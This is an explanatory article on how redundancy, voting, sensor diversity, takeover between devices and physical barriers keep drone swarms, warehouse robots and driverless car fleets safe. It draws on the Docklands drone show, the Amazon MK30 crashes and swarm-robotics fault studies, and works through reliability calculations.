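# Redundancy and physical barriers as safety mechanisms for drone swarms and other groups of autonomous devices

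## What groups of autonomous devices are and what makes them safe

An autonomous device is a machine that moves and acts without a person steering it from moment to moment. Companies now run such devices in large groups, including robots that carry shelves across warehouse floors. A swarm is a group that performs one task together, such as hundreds of drones that each form one point of a picture in the night sky. A fleet is a group of similar devices under one operator that do separate jobs but share software, data or infrastructure, such as driverless taxis that serve a whole city, each carrying its own passengers.

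Robotics researchers often use "swarm" more narrowly. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, describe the members of a swarm as making their own decisions using only local sensing and communication. Light-show drones don't meet this definition because a computer on the ground supplies their paths, but operators and accident investigators call them swarms too. The wider usage suits questions of safety because a falling drone does the same harm whether it or a ground computer planned its route.

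Two kinds of mechanism keep these groups safe. Redundancy and coordination let working parts or devices make up for failed ones, and physical barriers and hardware limits cap the harm whatever the software does. How well either works depends partly on which decisions a central computer makes and which the devices make themselves.

### A drone light show

*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2025) describes a typical system. The report covers a 2023 show at Melbourne's Docklands that lost 427 of its 500 drones in the harbour. Each drone has four rotors, measures 36 cm square, weighs 725 grams and carries a single colour-changing lamp. Up to 1,024 of them can fly together.

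The designers and crew settle almost everything about the show before take-off. The designers work out the flight paths in separate software and produce a file that gives each drone a list of timed waypoints and colour changes. The crew load this file into the ground control station, the computer and radio equipment they use to watch and command the group. They can raise or shift the whole show to clear an obstacle before they upload each drone's part to it. Once airborne, each drone follows its list independently, with about 1.5 metres between neighbours. The drones have no sensors to detect each other, so only accurate position and timing prevent collisions.

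Ordinary satellite positioning is too coarse for this, with errors of several metres, so the crew set up a stationary reference receiver near the launch site. Because the receiver stays at a fixed point, it can supply corrections for the satellite signals, which the drones use to find their positions to within centimetres. Even so, the ground software flags a drone as "too far" from its planned position only at 0.8 metres, so two neighbours that each drift 0.75 metres towards the other can close the 1.5-metre gap between them without either being flagged.

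The ground control station at Docklands consisted of a laptop, the reference receiver, a spectrum analyser for spotting radio interference, and a Wi-Fi network linking the laptop to every drone. The pilots could use the station to order one drone or all of them to hold position, return or land. Each drone stabilised itself, followed its waypoints and reacted to certain faults using its onboard systems.

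*Holodeck* (2021), a paper on displays made of small flying lights, classes such planning as centralised and offline, meaning that a computer calculates the paths once before the flight, assuming that every obstacle is known and the drones are reliable. If a bird entered the display area, a planner would have to calculate new paths during the flight. Other designs leave more decisions to the drones. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023), drones decide on board how to avoid one another or queue. They also used corrections from a ground station, without which they would have needed wider spacing and a larger flying area.

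### Warehouse robots and driverless cars

Amazon has deployed hundreds of thousands of mobile robots, according to *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from its robotics division. On its storage floors, robots slide under shelving units and carry them to workstations. A central coordinator assigns the tasks, and Amazon says that a central controller also tells many of these robots which line of floor stickers to follow, usually inside a fenced area. Proteus, a newer model, still gets its jobs from a central warehouse system but chooses its own path. Its sensors stop it when a person or object comes too close, so it can work outside the fences.

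*Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes an older design, the Kiva system, in which a program called the Job Manager matched orders to robots, shelves and stations, while a separate software agent for each robot planned its route. Central assignment has a practical advantage because, as the review *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025) observes, robots that negotiate only with their neighbours lack data about distant robots and so tend to reach solutions that are good locally. However the routes are planned, the robots share one floor, and *DeepFleet* lists congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves among the effects of several hundred robots getting in one another's way.

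A driverless car makes far more of its decisions on board. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its on-board software can ask a remote employee for information about a confusing scene but stays in control of the vehicle. Consistent with this, Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned for a US Senate inquiry said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the inquiry's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this.

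Waymo's cars drive themselves, but the company decides centrally where they may go. In November 2026, California banned them from its freeways after they had repeatedly entered construction zones. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

### Faults, failures and the means against them

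Accidents in such groups usually develop in steps, and engineers use a different word for each. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 10 kg drone with six rotors. The fault is a defect that develops in a winding of one motor. The motor loses thrust and the aircraft starts to roll. They estimate that, without intervention, it tilts past 30 degrees, roughly the limit of recovery, within 80 to 150 milliseconds. The loss of control is a failure, and an uncontrolled aircraft in a place where it can hit someone is a hazard. A safety mechanism can act at any of these steps, but in this example the on-board electronics have about a tenth of a second to respond, which is too short for a human pilot.

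| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect or abnormal state in a part | A damaged motor winding |
| Failure | The loss of a function that a part, device or group should perform | A drone can no longer hold its height |
| Hazard | A situation that can injure people | A drone out of control above a crowd |
| Redundancy | More parts, sensors or devices than the task needs, so that some can fail | A second battery that can power the drone alone |
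| Diversity | Redundancy built from different kinds of part or software, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all | A camera that backs up a satellite receiver |
| Common-cause failure | The failure of several parts or devices from one shared cause | The same software defect in every car of a fleet |
| Failsafe action | What a device does by itself when it detects a fault | A drone with a low battery flies back and lands |
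| Physical barrier | An object or stretch of empty space that keeps a device or its debris from people without relying on the device's software | A fence around a robot floor |
| Hardware limit | A property or mechanism of the device itself that bounds what it can do | A guard around a propeller |

Winfield and colleagues separate random hardware faults from design errors. Redundancy can protect against a hardware fault, as when a spare motor takes over from one that has worn out, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistake as the first. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in spring 2026 because they might not stop fully before a flooded road, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026). Another car from the same fleet would therefore not have been a useful backup.

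A measure may also resemble a barrier without being one. Some Amazon employees who walk onto the robot floor wear a vest that signals their position, and the robots slow down, take another route or stop. Unlike a fence, the vest protects its wearer only while the signal and the robots' software work.

Failsafe actions differ widely in the danger they pose to people below. *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows* (Park, Mok and Au, 2026) lists the responses available in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, including returning to the launch site, landing, hovering and immediately stopping the motors. Stopping the motors makes the drone fall, which may be the safest choice over an empty harbour but the worst over a street.

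### Finishing the task and hurting nobody

People who call a group of devices robust or reliable usually mean that it will finish its task, but "safe" should mean that it will not hurt anyone. In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) ask that a swarm be safe for the public, the environment and itself, but preventing injury to people is the part that regulators and bystanders will insist on.

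Keeping a group of devices working and keeping it from harming people are easily confused. Wurman and colleagues wrote that the Kiva system had no single point of failure, because when one robot breaks down the others keep working. That claim covers the system's output but not whether the broken robot hit anything. In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) criticize researchers for often assuming that swarms are robust without testing it. They propose a measure that adds the percentage change in performance to the percentage of devices that have failed, and a positive result counts as robust. If 10 robots out of 100 fail and deliveries drop by 6%, the score is −6 + 10 = +4, which counts as robust even if each of the failed robots ran into a person.

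The same fault can have very different effects in different groups of devices. Winfield and colleagues examined the ways one robot in a laboratory swarm could fail and how each would affect the group. Complete failure was the least harmful, because the other robots treated the failed one as an obstacle and drove around it, whereas a drone that fails completely at 100 metres falls.

A calculation shows how much the aims can differ. Suppose that 1,000 drones fly a show and each has a 0.0001 probability of failing during the flight, independently of the rest. The picture stays intact as long as at least 990 of them work, so the show is spoiled only if eleven or more fail. (Engineers call this a k-out-of-n system, with k = 990 and n = 1,000.) On average 0.1 drones fail per flight, and the binomial probability of eleven or more failures is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is negligible in practice.

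The chance that all 1,000 drones work is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so at least one drone fails in roughly one show in ten. Over 100 shows, an operator should expect about ten failed drones but no spoiled pictures.

Spare drones do nothing to close this gap. Park and colleagues propose keeping unlit spares in the air to replace any drones that drop out. This is sensible if the aim is to continue the show, but each spare is another object that can fall. With 100 extra drones of the same quality in the air, the chance of at least one failure rises from 9.5% to 10.4%. To reduce the chance to 0.1%, the operator of the original 1,000 would need drones that fail on one flight in a million, a hundred times less often.

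This result depends largely on the drones failing independently. If each drone has the same 0.0001 probability of failure, but all the failures come from one shared cause that affects the whole group in one flight out of 10,000, the chance of a spoiled show rises from 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴. Fewer flights have any failure, but in those that do, all thousand drones fail together.

Giacomossi and colleagues set separate mission and safety targets for a search-and-rescue swarm. Their targets are to fail to find the missing person less than once in 1,000 flight hours, to have an uncontrolled crash of one drone less than once in 10 million, and to have a collision of several drones less than once in a billion. The crash target is 10,000 times stricter than the mission target, which is debatable because a missed survivor may die. The framework is a design on paper, without flight tests. Even a strict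 target for each drone allows more frequent crashes in a large group. If each of 1,000 drones only just met the crash target, the group would have a crash about once in 10,000 hours.

A failed drone need not injure anyone, however, and the steps between failure and injury are where most safety mechanisms act. For small risks, the expected number of injuries per flight from failed drones is roughly

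N × p × q × h

where N is the number of drones, p the probability that one of them fails, q the share of failures that end in an uncontrolled fall, and h the average number of people that a falling drone injures. In the show above, N × p is 0.1. If, purely for illustration, half of the failures end in a fall and one fall in a hundred injures somebody, the result is 0.0005, or one injury in 2,000 shows. Clearing people from the ground below so that only one fall in 10,000 hurts anyone would stretch this to one in 200,000, with no improvement to the drones at all.

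Spare drones raise N. Backup parts inside each drone lower p, and a failsafe action that turns a fall into a landing lowers q. Barriers and hardware limits lower h. The product does not count the harm from a drone that correctly follows a wrong path into a crowd, because that drone has not failed in any of these senses. Assessing a mechanism therefore means asking which aim it serves, how much it helps, and whether it still works when devices fail together or correctly follow wrong instructions.

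## Backup parts and voting inside one device

Many drones don't have backups for all their key features, although the University of Southampton describes drones as having them. The light-show drones at Docklands had four rotors each and needed all four to fly normally. Backup parts make a device less likely to fail during a flight, but they add weight, can fail themselves, and help only if the device can start using them in time.

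### When a motor stops

A multirotor drone steers by changing the speeds of its rotors. Speeding up all of them lifts the drone, and speeding up one side tilts it. Each rotor also twists the body in the opposite direction to its spin, so designers make half the rotors turn clockwise and half anticlockwise to cancel the twists. The flight controller, the small computer that stabilises the drone, therefore manages four quantities: total thrust, sideways tilt, forward tilt and heading.

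Many times a second, the controller compares the drone's measured tilt and rotation with the values it needs, calculates a correction and divides the correction among the motors. If one motor stops, a controller that can cope with the loss goes through these steps:

1. The side with the dead motor drops, and the gyroscopes register the rotation.
2. The controller reacts as it would to a gust, ordering more thrust on the low side and less on the high side. Part of that order goes to the dead motor, so the correction falls short.
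3. Fault-detection software compares each motor's commanded speed with its actual speed, or the drone's rotation with the rotation that the commands should have produced. It has to wait long enough to rule out a gust or a noisy reading.
4. The controller removes the dead motor from its calculation and divides the work among the others, slowing the opposite motor to keep the drone level.
5. If the remaining motors can't do everything, the controller gives priority to staying level and holding height, lets the heading go, and lands.

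For the 10 kg drone in the example by Giacomossi and colleagues, the first four steps have to fit into 80 to 150 milliseconds.

A drone with four identical rotors, evenly spaced in a circle and with neighbours spinning in opposite directions, has little margin if one fails. If the front rotor stops, the rear one would tip the drone over, so the controller has to slow it almost to a stop. The left and right rotors then carry the whole weight, at twice their normal thrust. They also spin in the same direction, so nothing cancels their torque and the drone spins around its vertical axis. A suitable controller can still land the drone, but an ordinary one can't.

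A six-rotor drone that loses a motor can shut down the opposite one, leaving two rotors turning each way. Each remaining rotor then carries a quarter of the weight instead of a sixth, and the drone can hover without spinning. However, these four rotors can't correct a tilt towards or away from the dead motor without also turning the drone, so its heading drifts in gusts. An eight-rotor drone that loses a motor can still control lift, roll, pitch and yaw independently.

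| Rotors | Extra thrust from the hardest-working rotor after one stops | Least total thrust the intact drone needs, as a multiple of its weight | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 2.0 | Height and tilt, while spinning |
| 6 | 50% | 1.5 | Height and tilt, with limited control of heading |
| 8 | 41% | 1.4 | Height, tilt and heading |

These are minimums for hovering in still air, and a heavy package can use up the spare thrust.

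More rotors also mean more motors that can fail. If each motor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping during a flight, independently of the others, a four-rotor drone that can't survive losing one crashes on about 4 flights in 10,000. An eight-rotor drone loses a motor twice as often, but it loses two on the same flight only about 3 times in 10 million. The extra motors don't help if the battery runs out, because all eight stop.

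Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six motors, according to the FAA, the American aviation regulator. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that two of the company's drones collided in September 2024 during tests of flight with an engine out. In November 2025 an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, damaging its propellers, then landed by itself without hurting anyone. To make such a landing, an MK30 switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. The Waco landing is encouraging, although the propellers had only "some damage" and the drone was just taking off.

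### Two-out-of-three voting

Sensors and flight computers pose a different problem, because a faulty one may keep producing plausible output. If one altimeter reads 66 metres and another reads zero, the device can detect a fault but not identify which altimeter has it. With a third altimeter, the device can use the majority reading.

Suppose that each of three units fails with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three fail, which has probability p³. Adding these gives

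P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01, the result is 0.000298, so a single unit fails about 34 times as often as three units that vote. The advantage disappears at p = 0.5. Above that, voting makes failure more likely because the majority is usually wrong.

Voting suits short flights with repairs in between. If units fail at a constant rate and last 1,000 hours on average, the first of three fails after an average of 333 hours and the second after another 500. An unrepaired trio therefore lasts 833 hours on average, less than a single unit. But on a half-hour flight that starts with three working units, the chance of failure falls from about 1 in 2,000 for one unit to less than 1 in a million for the trio.

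The formula leaves out the voter, the circuit or program that compares the three outputs. If the voter fails with probability v, the total is roughly

v + 3p² − 2p³

A voter with v = 0.001 raises the total failure probability from 0.0003 to 0.0013, so it causes more than three-quarters of the failures. With v = 0.01, the arrangement does slightly worse than a single unit without a voter. Engineers therefore keep voters very simple, or build three of them and have each drive its own motor or actuator. For measurements such as height, a voter can output the middle value. Readings of 66.1, 65.8 and 0 metres give 65.8, whereas their average would be about 44, which is far too low.

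A shared power supply adds to the total in the same way. If three computers draw on one supply that fails once in 1,000 flights, having a third computer does not prevent those failures. Separate supplies remove this weakness if fuses or similar parts stop a short circuit in one from draining the others.

### Detecting a fault and masking it

A device with two redundant units can detect a fault by comparing their outputs. Masking the fault, which means continuing to operate correctly despite it, requires at least a third unit or some other way to tell which output is correct. Detection is enough if the device has a safe state to fall back on.

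Knight and Leveson describe two systems that compared the outputs of two programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a delay and the crew could land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

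A warehouse robot can use the same approach because it can usually stop. With p = 0.01, a robot that halts whenever its two computers disagree will halt on about 2% of its runs, twice as often as one computer alone would fail. It will act on a wrong answer at most once in 10,000 runs, when both computers make the same error. A drone in the air has no equally safe way to stop. Amazon says that a separate computer on the MK30 monitors the main flight-control program and can hand over to a backup controller, which flies the drone home. This works only if the monitor detects the problem and the backup doesn't share it.

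Masking can keep the crew from noticing the first failure. Once one of three units has failed, both of the others must work, and the chance of failure rises from 0.0003 to about 0.02. The voter should therefore report every disagreement so that the crew can replace the failed unit before the next flight.

### Different kinds of sensor

The figure of 0.0003 assumes that the sensors fail independently, and three identical sensors in the same weather may not. Suppose each still fails on 1% of flights, but a tenth of those failures come from rain or dust that affects all three at once. (Engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor.) The vote then fails on about 0.12% of flights, four times the 0.03% calculated for independent failures, and adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring the figure below 0.1%.

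Different kinds of sensor have different weaknesses. Rain can disrupt a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but has little effect on a mechanical switch that closes when the drone's weight rests on it. Mud may jam the switch without affecting a barometer, which estimates height from air pressure. If no single cause affects two of the three, the designer can accept somewhat worse sensors. A vote among three different sensors that each fail on 1.5% of flights fails on 0.07% of flights, compared with 0.12% for three identical sensors that are individually more reliable.

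Using different types of sensors makes their readings harder to compare. When a drone flies over a roof, its barometer and lidar should disagree, because the barometer measures height above a reference pressure level and the lidar measures the distance to whatever is below. The software has to allow for such differences without mistaking a real fault for one.

### Programs written independently

Engineers have tried to get the same benefit for software by having separate teams write several programs from one specification and taking a vote among the outputs. This is called N-version programming, and its promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

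Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment directly tested the assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to check radar echoes against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

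Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Many of the shared mistakes were errors of reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the program's limited precision. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that the researchers examined first each appeared in programs from both universities.

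Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were novices following a casual process and that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. They conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard test cases. The critics also pointed to a later experiment in which only one pair among 82 faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that different mistakes can still make two programs fail on the same input. Their strongest evidence was a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended. The project's researchers, including one of the critics,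 also found that the failures weren't independent.

Another objection concerned what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted one whenever a majority of the programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. One critic argued that the system gives a wrong result only when the wrong answers match. Which definition makes sense depends on the device. If two programs fail in different ways, no majority exists and the voter can detect the problem. Detection is enough for a railway signal, but not for a drone that needs a motor command immediately.

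Voting still helped a great deal. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote of three, an improvement of roughly 17 times. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about one in a million, going by the failure counts in the 1986 paper. In the NASA project, voting reduced the rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. These gains are worth having but far smaller than the formula predicts. Testing a million cases reveals little about failures that occur once in a billion. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

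AI systems have since made it easier to write extra programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs in three programming languages, written by AI coding tools from different companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and voting reduced this to 131 across all possible groups of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it can't correct an error that two of the three share.

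### The Amazon crashes of December 2024

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), which carries Bloomberg's report, describes two crashes at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. Shortly before 10 a.m., an MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to land. At about 217 feet (66 metres) it cut the power to all six propellers, fell and was destroyed. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). A fall from either height lasts about four seconds.

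The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, attributed the loss of power to an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB record, which gives this cause and lists no injuries. The agency also told the New York Post that the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down", according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025).

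Bloomberg, which had also seen NTSB documents, concluded from them that the false readings came from lidar sensors that the update had made more susceptible to errors in rain. It reported that the drones were flying through light rain, but according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The role of rain is therefore uncertain, but the finding of a wrong altitude after a software update doesn't depend on it.

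The claim about missing backup sensors comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The earlier MK27 had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. One source said the MK27 confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three sources said the switches might have prevented the crashes. One suggested that Amazon dropped them because the MK30 releases packages from about 13 feet (4 metres), whereas the MK27 was designed to land in customers' gardens.

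If the two-out-of-three rule worked as described, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped an MK27's motors in the air. Suppose, for illustration, that the lidar falsely indicates the ground on one flight in 100 and that each switch independently sticks in the closed position on one flight in 1,000. A drone that relies on the lidar alone would cut its motors in the air on one flight in 100, and a drone with the two-out-of-three rule would do so on about one in 48,000. The rule would still have been weakened by having two sensors of the same kind, since one hard knock might have jammed both. The switches also sent information to software, whereas an interlock physically blocks an action until a condition is met.

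Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It also said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design. Amazon is right that nobody can be sure how an MK30 with switches would have behaved, since the update might also have changed the landing rule. But Amazon didn't explain in its reply why a wrong altitude was enough to stop every motor.

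Amazon had promoted the MK30 as a drone in which no single point of failure could cause a loss of control. To prepare it for rain, Amazon had submerged spinning motors in water and sprayed the drone from several angles. Those tests checked for water damage, but not whether the software interprets its sensors correctly in the wet. Having six motors gave no protection either, because the software switched them all off when it wrongly detected a landing.

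Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025. In a statement quoted by Drone News Africa, it said that the crashes were "not the primary reason" and that it expected such incidents in tests. It had also found that dust in Arizona could disturb the altitude readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading can't cause an accident, but it declined to describe how they work. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new inputs differ enough from the lidar to keep working when rain or dust disrupts it.

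## Devices that take over from one another

Backup parts can keep a damaged device working. If it fails anyway, the group may still finish its task by giving the work to another device. Suppose that a warehouse robot stalls in an aisle with a shelf on its back. Replacing it takes four steps:

1. Detect the fault. The central software gets no answer from the robot, or finds that it has stayed in one place for too long.
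2. Exclude the robot. The software gives it no more jobs and marks its spot as blocked, so that other robots plan their routes around it.
3. Reassign its task. The stalled robot still holds the shelf, so another robot has to fetch the same goods from a different one.
4. Close the gap. The replacement drives over from wherever it was. In a formation of drones, a spare flies to the empty position or the remaining drones spread out to fill it.

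A swarm without a central computer has to do all this through signals between neighbouring devices. Excluding a faulty device is the easiest step to overlook, but it matters because a device that has only partly failed can hold up every device around it.

### How many spares a task needs

Suppose that n devices start a task, that each keeps working to the end with probability r, independently of the others, and that the task needs at least k of them. The probability that the group finishes is

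R = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i devices out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly i devices survive. Two-out-of-three voting is the case with k = 2 and n = 3.

If a job needs four robots and each has a 0.9 probability of getting through a shift, a group of four with no spare completes 0.9⁴, or 66%, of shifts. A fifth robot raises this to 92%, the sum of the probabilities that exactly four survive (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328) and that all five do (0.9⁵ = 0.590). A sixth raises it to 98%, but the average number of breakdowns per shift also rises, from 0.4 with four robots to 0.6 with six.

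The formula also assumes that every takeover works. If only nine in ten succeed, the five robots finish 89% of shifts instead of 92%. More seriously, the formula counts a failed robot as absent, when in practice it may get in the way.

### A robot that fails halfway

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) studied how failed robots affect the rest of a swarm. Their robots had to find a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. The robots didn't know their positions and stayed together by radio. Each one repeatedly broadcast its identity and a list of its neighbours. It turned back if it lost contact with a neighbour that only two or three of its other neighbours could still hear. A robot that detected the beacon turned back whenever it lost contact with any neighbour. This difference gradually drew the swarm towards the beacon.

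The researchers did a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they went through the faults that one or a few robots could develop and judged how each would affect the swarm.

| What fails in one robot | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | The robot stays in the radio network and anchors the swarm |
| Radio | The robot wanders off at random and the others avoid it |
| Avoidance sensors | The robot may hit obstacles or the beacon |
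| Beacon sensor | Almost none |
| Control system | Hard to predict |
| Everything | The robot becomes a stationary obstacle |

Winfield and colleagues paired each of the six faults with each of five swarm tasks, such as staying together and moving to the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. All six serious cases combined a fault in the motors or the control system with a task that required the swarm to move.

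A robot whose wheels have stopped hinders a swarm more than one that has lost power, because it keeps broadcasting. Its neighbours still count it as a member, so when they move ahead and begin to lose contact with it, the rule that keeps the swarm together makes them turn back. A robot without power broadcasts nothing, so its neighbours drop it from their lists and don't turn back for it.

These severities are judgements, not measurements, of how much each fault affects the task. A ranking by danger to people would look different. An anchored swarm stays roughly where it is and seldom hurts anyone, but a robot that wanders off without a radio or no longer detects obstacles could run into somebody. Winfield and Nembrini classed both of these faults as minor, although they acknowledged that a stray robot may be undesirable in some places.

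### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Winfield and colleagues also put the two kinds of failure into a simple formula. If each robot has a probability a of becoming an anchor and a probability d of dying completely, the reliability of a swarm of N robots is

R = (1 − a)ᴺ − dᴺ

The formula treats the swarm as working if no robot has become an anchor and at least one is still alive. Every extra robot makes it less likely that all of them die but more likely that one becomes an anchor. With a = 0.001 and d = 0.1, the best size is between three and four robots, and a swarm of 100 works only 90% of the time. The formula is too crude for design, since one robot can't surround anything and one anchor doesn't always stop a swarm.

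Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured how much an anchor matters. They used ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots, which had to move to a beacon as a group. Each robot flashed infrared light to its neighbours. A robot that had not needed to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turned towards the centre of the flashes, which kept the group together. Robots in direct view of the beacon kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, so the group moved towards the beacon. A single robot could not have found its way, because its sensor detected whether the beacon was visible but not its direction. The method needed at least five robots.

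The researchers made robots fail on purpose and timed how long the swarm took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each type of failure. A failed robot that did not slow the swarm would have dropped behind after 328 seconds on average. One dead robot raised this to 387 seconds, and two raised it to 453. One robot with dead motors but working infrared raised it to 879 seconds. With two such robots, the average was 1,279 seconds, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. Times varied so much between runs that the extra 59 seconds for one dead robot could be chance, but the extra 551 seconds for one robot with dead motors and working infrared is too large for that.

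Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what would happen in larger swarms. A larger swarm is wider, so it has farther to travel before its last robot is clear of the failed one, and it also moves more slowly. The width grows with the square root of N and the speed falls with the square root of N. The time needed to escape is therefore proportional to N:

t = 87.9 seconds × N

The constant comes from the 879 seconds that ten robots needed to escape from one anchor. The researchers assumed that a swarm copes as long as 90% of its robots work, because ten robots always escaped from one anchor but not always from two. They also assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails. The reliability is then the k-out-of-n formula with k = 0.9N and r = e^(−t / 8 hours). Working it out for four sizes gives:

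| Robots | Time to escape from an anchor | Average number of failures in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 26 | 10 | Below 0.001 |

In a larger swarm, more robots fail per hour and each escape takes longer, so the number of failures during an escape grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size. But the number of failures the swarm can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size. In this model, the average number of failures exceeds what the swarm can tolerate at about 35 robots. If the robots last 24 hours on average instead of eight, a swarm can have 70 members instead of 20 before its reliability drops to about 0.9.

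The result depends on several assumptions. The 90% threshold and the escape time come from ten robots, and nobody tested whether they hold for 40. The eight hours come from a study that tracked 13 robots of other makes for two years. The model assumes that the swarm stays circular at every size and that robots fail independently. Most importantly, it assumes that every failure is the worst kind, in which the motors are dead but the robot still sends a signal. In the trials with dead robots, ten robots always escaped from two failures and took 387 seconds to escape from one. With these values, the same model predicts that failures exceed what the swarm can tolerate at about 165 robots instead of about 35.

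The model also applies only to tasks that robots must do together. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish these from tasks that any single robot could complete, where extra robots only speed up the work. The light-show drones at Docklands had no rule that drew them towards their neighbours, so a failed one could not have anchored the rest. Bjerknes and Winfield's broader point holds despite these limits, because one counterexample refutes the claim that swarms become robust just by being large.

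### Detecting a faulty neighbour

If a swarm could identify its anchors, the other robots could ignore their signals and move on. Winfield and colleagues proposed this as a kind of immune response. However, a simple check may miss a partly failed robot. Many systems have each device send a regular "still working" message and treat silence as a failure, but a robot whose wheels have failed can keep sending the message if its radio still works.

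Robots can also detect faults in their neighbours by observing their behaviour. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, used internal models to compare each robot's observed movements with a simulation. Other researchers have robots compare several neighbours' observations of the same robot. *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2013) describes a method, based on the synchronised flashing of fireflies, in which working robots find failed ones and can then grip and remove them.

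O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, uses a method that compares each robot with the rest of the swarm:

1. Each robot records its speed, turning rate and power use in five-second samples.
2. About every 50 seconds, it compares the patterns in these samples with the recent behaviour of the other robots.
3. A pattern's score rises if the robot keeps producing it and falls if other robots produce it too.
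4. If the score passes a threshold, the method reports a fault. Patterns that resemble earlier faults reach the threshold sooner.

The method checks sensors by finding pairs of robots in which one detects the other but is not detected in return, which suggests that the second robot's sensor range has shrunk.

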